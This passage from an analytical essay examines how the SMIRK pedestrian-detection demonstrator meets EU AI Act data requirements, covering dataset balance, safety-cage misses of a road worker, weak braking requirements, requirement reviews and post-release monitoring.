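Two entries conflict with the published log. The log lists walking and running speeds of one to four metres a second, so nobody in the generated data stands still, although the requirement explicitly includes people standing still. The log also doesn't describe any images that show the effects of a system failure. A numbered list of requirements makes such gaps easy to find, which is a good argument for the method even where the team didn't follow it fully.

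The claim about types of pedestrian is true by construction, because Borg and colleagues used the catalogue, not traffic observations or accident statistics, to decide who was in the ODD. This is reasonable for a system that drives only in that simulator, where the catalogue contains everyone the car can meet, but the carmaker has no such catalogue of the people its customers will meet.

Whether the dataset is balanced depends on the target. Children make up 12.5% of the data, men 50% and women 37.5%, because one of the eight human figures is a child, four are men and three are women. The team wanted the data to resemble fatal accidents in Sweden, where people under 20 account for 12% of the victims, but with more women. In all pedestrian accidents, people under 20 account for 27%, so with that target the dataset would have less than half the children it needed.

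### The road worker

Borg and colleagues divided the eight figures among the three datasets so that a model could not pass a test by recognising a figure it had seen in training. The development data contained two men and a woman in ordinary clothes. The boy, the road worker and a woman in business clothes appeared only in the verification data. This split makes the test more independent, but only the three datasets together contain all types of pedestrian. Article 10 allows datasets to meet its criteria in combination, but a model can learn only from its training data.

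SMIRK has a "safety cage", which includes a second network that rejects anything unlike the training images, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. In verification, the detector produced too many false alarms to meet its requirement without the cage. Adding the cage reduced false alarms within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but increased the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

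Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 came from images of the road worker, the only man in the verification data. The cage probably rejected him so often because nobody like him had appeared in training. The paper's log of erroneous behaviour covers children and partial views, but not him.

The detector still passed because its overall miss rate was 3.2%, below the limit of 7% within 50 metres. But with the cage on, it missed 226 of the 1,031 people partly visible at the edge of the image, or 22%. These cases made up only 0.5% of the verification images, so they hardly affected the overall rate. The ODD also excludes parked vans, so the results provide no evidence about whether the detector would spot a child stepping out from behind one.

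Counting images may not give the right risk for the road worker either. Once the cage rejects an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter. The worker's 616 scenarios contain about 112 images each on average, so the 2,546 rejections could come from a couple of dozen scenarios or be spread over all of them. If they are spread over all of them, a miss rate of under 4% per image could mean a much higher rate per encounter. SMIRK did brake for the worker in all four of the main system tests that included him, which is reassuring, but four tests are too few to settle the question.

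The system tests also show that a requirement can be too weak. SMIRK was required to begin emergency braking when a collision was imminent, and it did so in all 25 planned scenarios with a pedestrian. Two of those tests count as passes even though the car hit the pedestrian, once at nearly 58 kilometres an hour. The collisions happened because the pedestrian had started only 15 or 20 metres away.

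### Who checks that the requirements are right?

Under AMLAS, the argument about a learned component explicitly assumes that the component's safety requirements are correct, and the safety case for the whole car has to support this assumption. This division of work is sensible, but if the team responsible for the car never thought of wheelchair users, the detector can be unsafe for them even when the whole data argument is valid. Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between what people intend and what they write down a "semantic gap". They accept that it is very hard to write even a credible set of requirements for an open environment, let alone a complete one.

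SMIRK's partners did this checking themselves. They held a workshop on hazards, then formally inspected the system and data requirements with reviewers from the organisations that wrote the paper. They also estimated how much work remained using capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals.

Suppose Ann finds 12 problems in the carmaker's requirements, Ben finds ten, and six are on both lists. Ann has found six of Ben's ten, so if they work independently, she has probably found about 60% of all the problems:

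total ≈ (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together they have found 16, so about four should remain. But if neither of them thinks about wheelchair users, that omission is on neither list and doesn't affect the estimate.

It also matters who is responsible for these judgements. Borg and colleagues report that their industrial partners were very reluctant to have their names anywhere that might suggest liability, so the project removed most of the information about who contributed what. They acknowledge that this weakens the paper's validity. The omission was understandable for a research demonstrator, but a regulator would need to know who decided that eight figures were enough.

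Two other works give reasons to doubt that developers can close this gap at all. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* argues that nobody can show that a sample represents an unknown distribution. It also lists the difficulty of specification as a main challenge. Traditional certification starts from a complete description of what a system should do and traces every part of the design back to it. Developers often choose machine learning because they can't write such a description. If they use a dataset instead, they have nothing complete to check the dataset against.

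*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) stresses how far machine learning is from safety engineering. Machine-learning developers usually aim for good average performance on data that resemble the training data, whereas safety engineers worry about rare failures with serious consequences. A system in an open environment will also keep encountering things its data didn't contain. On this view, a better dataset helps, but a high score on it is the wrong kind of evidence for a safety claim.

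Both objections are largely right about any argument that ends with "the data meet the requirements". They weaken a narrower argument less, if the developer states its assumptions, restricts where people may use the system, tests the system on independent data and says what evidence would prove the argument wrong.

Stated assumptions may still be false, but outsiders can dispute them. SMIRK's dataset is 185 gigabytes, too large for anyone to find out by browsing who is missing from it. An organisation for wheelchair users could read the list of eight figures in a minute and object. The carmaker should therefore show its list to people who had no part in writing it, which the SMIRK project did only by publishing.

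Restricting a system's use to certain conditions can address the white paper's complaint about specification, because one quiet road in daylight is easier to describe completely than all roads. But the car has to detect when it leaves those conditions. Without such a check, a restriction such as "daylight only" relies on the driver to follow it. SMIRK's safety cage first examined the whole image, with promising results for nightfall and heavy fog, but it could not tell a pedestrian from a simple object. The team then limited it to the area around the detected object. This made it better at rejecting objects but removed the view of the surroundings that had helped it detect darkness or fog. Borg and colleagues expect later designs to combine several views of the image.

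SMIRK's test data were only partly independent. Engineers from a different company led the verification, using figures that the developers had not used. But all three datasets came from the same simulator and the same 616 scenarios, so any mistake in the simulator or scenarios would affect both training and testing. The carmaker could make its test data more independent by having another team film in another city with its own cameras and labelling rules, although that team could still share the carmaker's ideas about who counts as a pedestrian.

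Monitoring after release can test assumptions that nobody could check beforehand, provided they are written as numbers in the assurance case. Suppose a carmaker assumes that wheelchair users appear in one crossing scene in 1,000. Reviewers should find about ten in 10,000 randomly chosen crossing scenes from customers' cars. If the assumption is right, they will find 20 or more only about once in 300 such checks. The carmaker can commit in advance to treating a count of 20 or more as enough evidence that its target distribution is wrong, and to recalculating every figure that depends on that distribution.

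The AI Act also requires companies to monitor high-risk systems after sale, and the European Union's 2026 amendment requires the Commission to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans by September 2027. A monitoring plan can overturn a safety case only if someone has to act on the result, so the carmaker's plan should name the person who must restrict or withdraw the detector when the count reaches 20.
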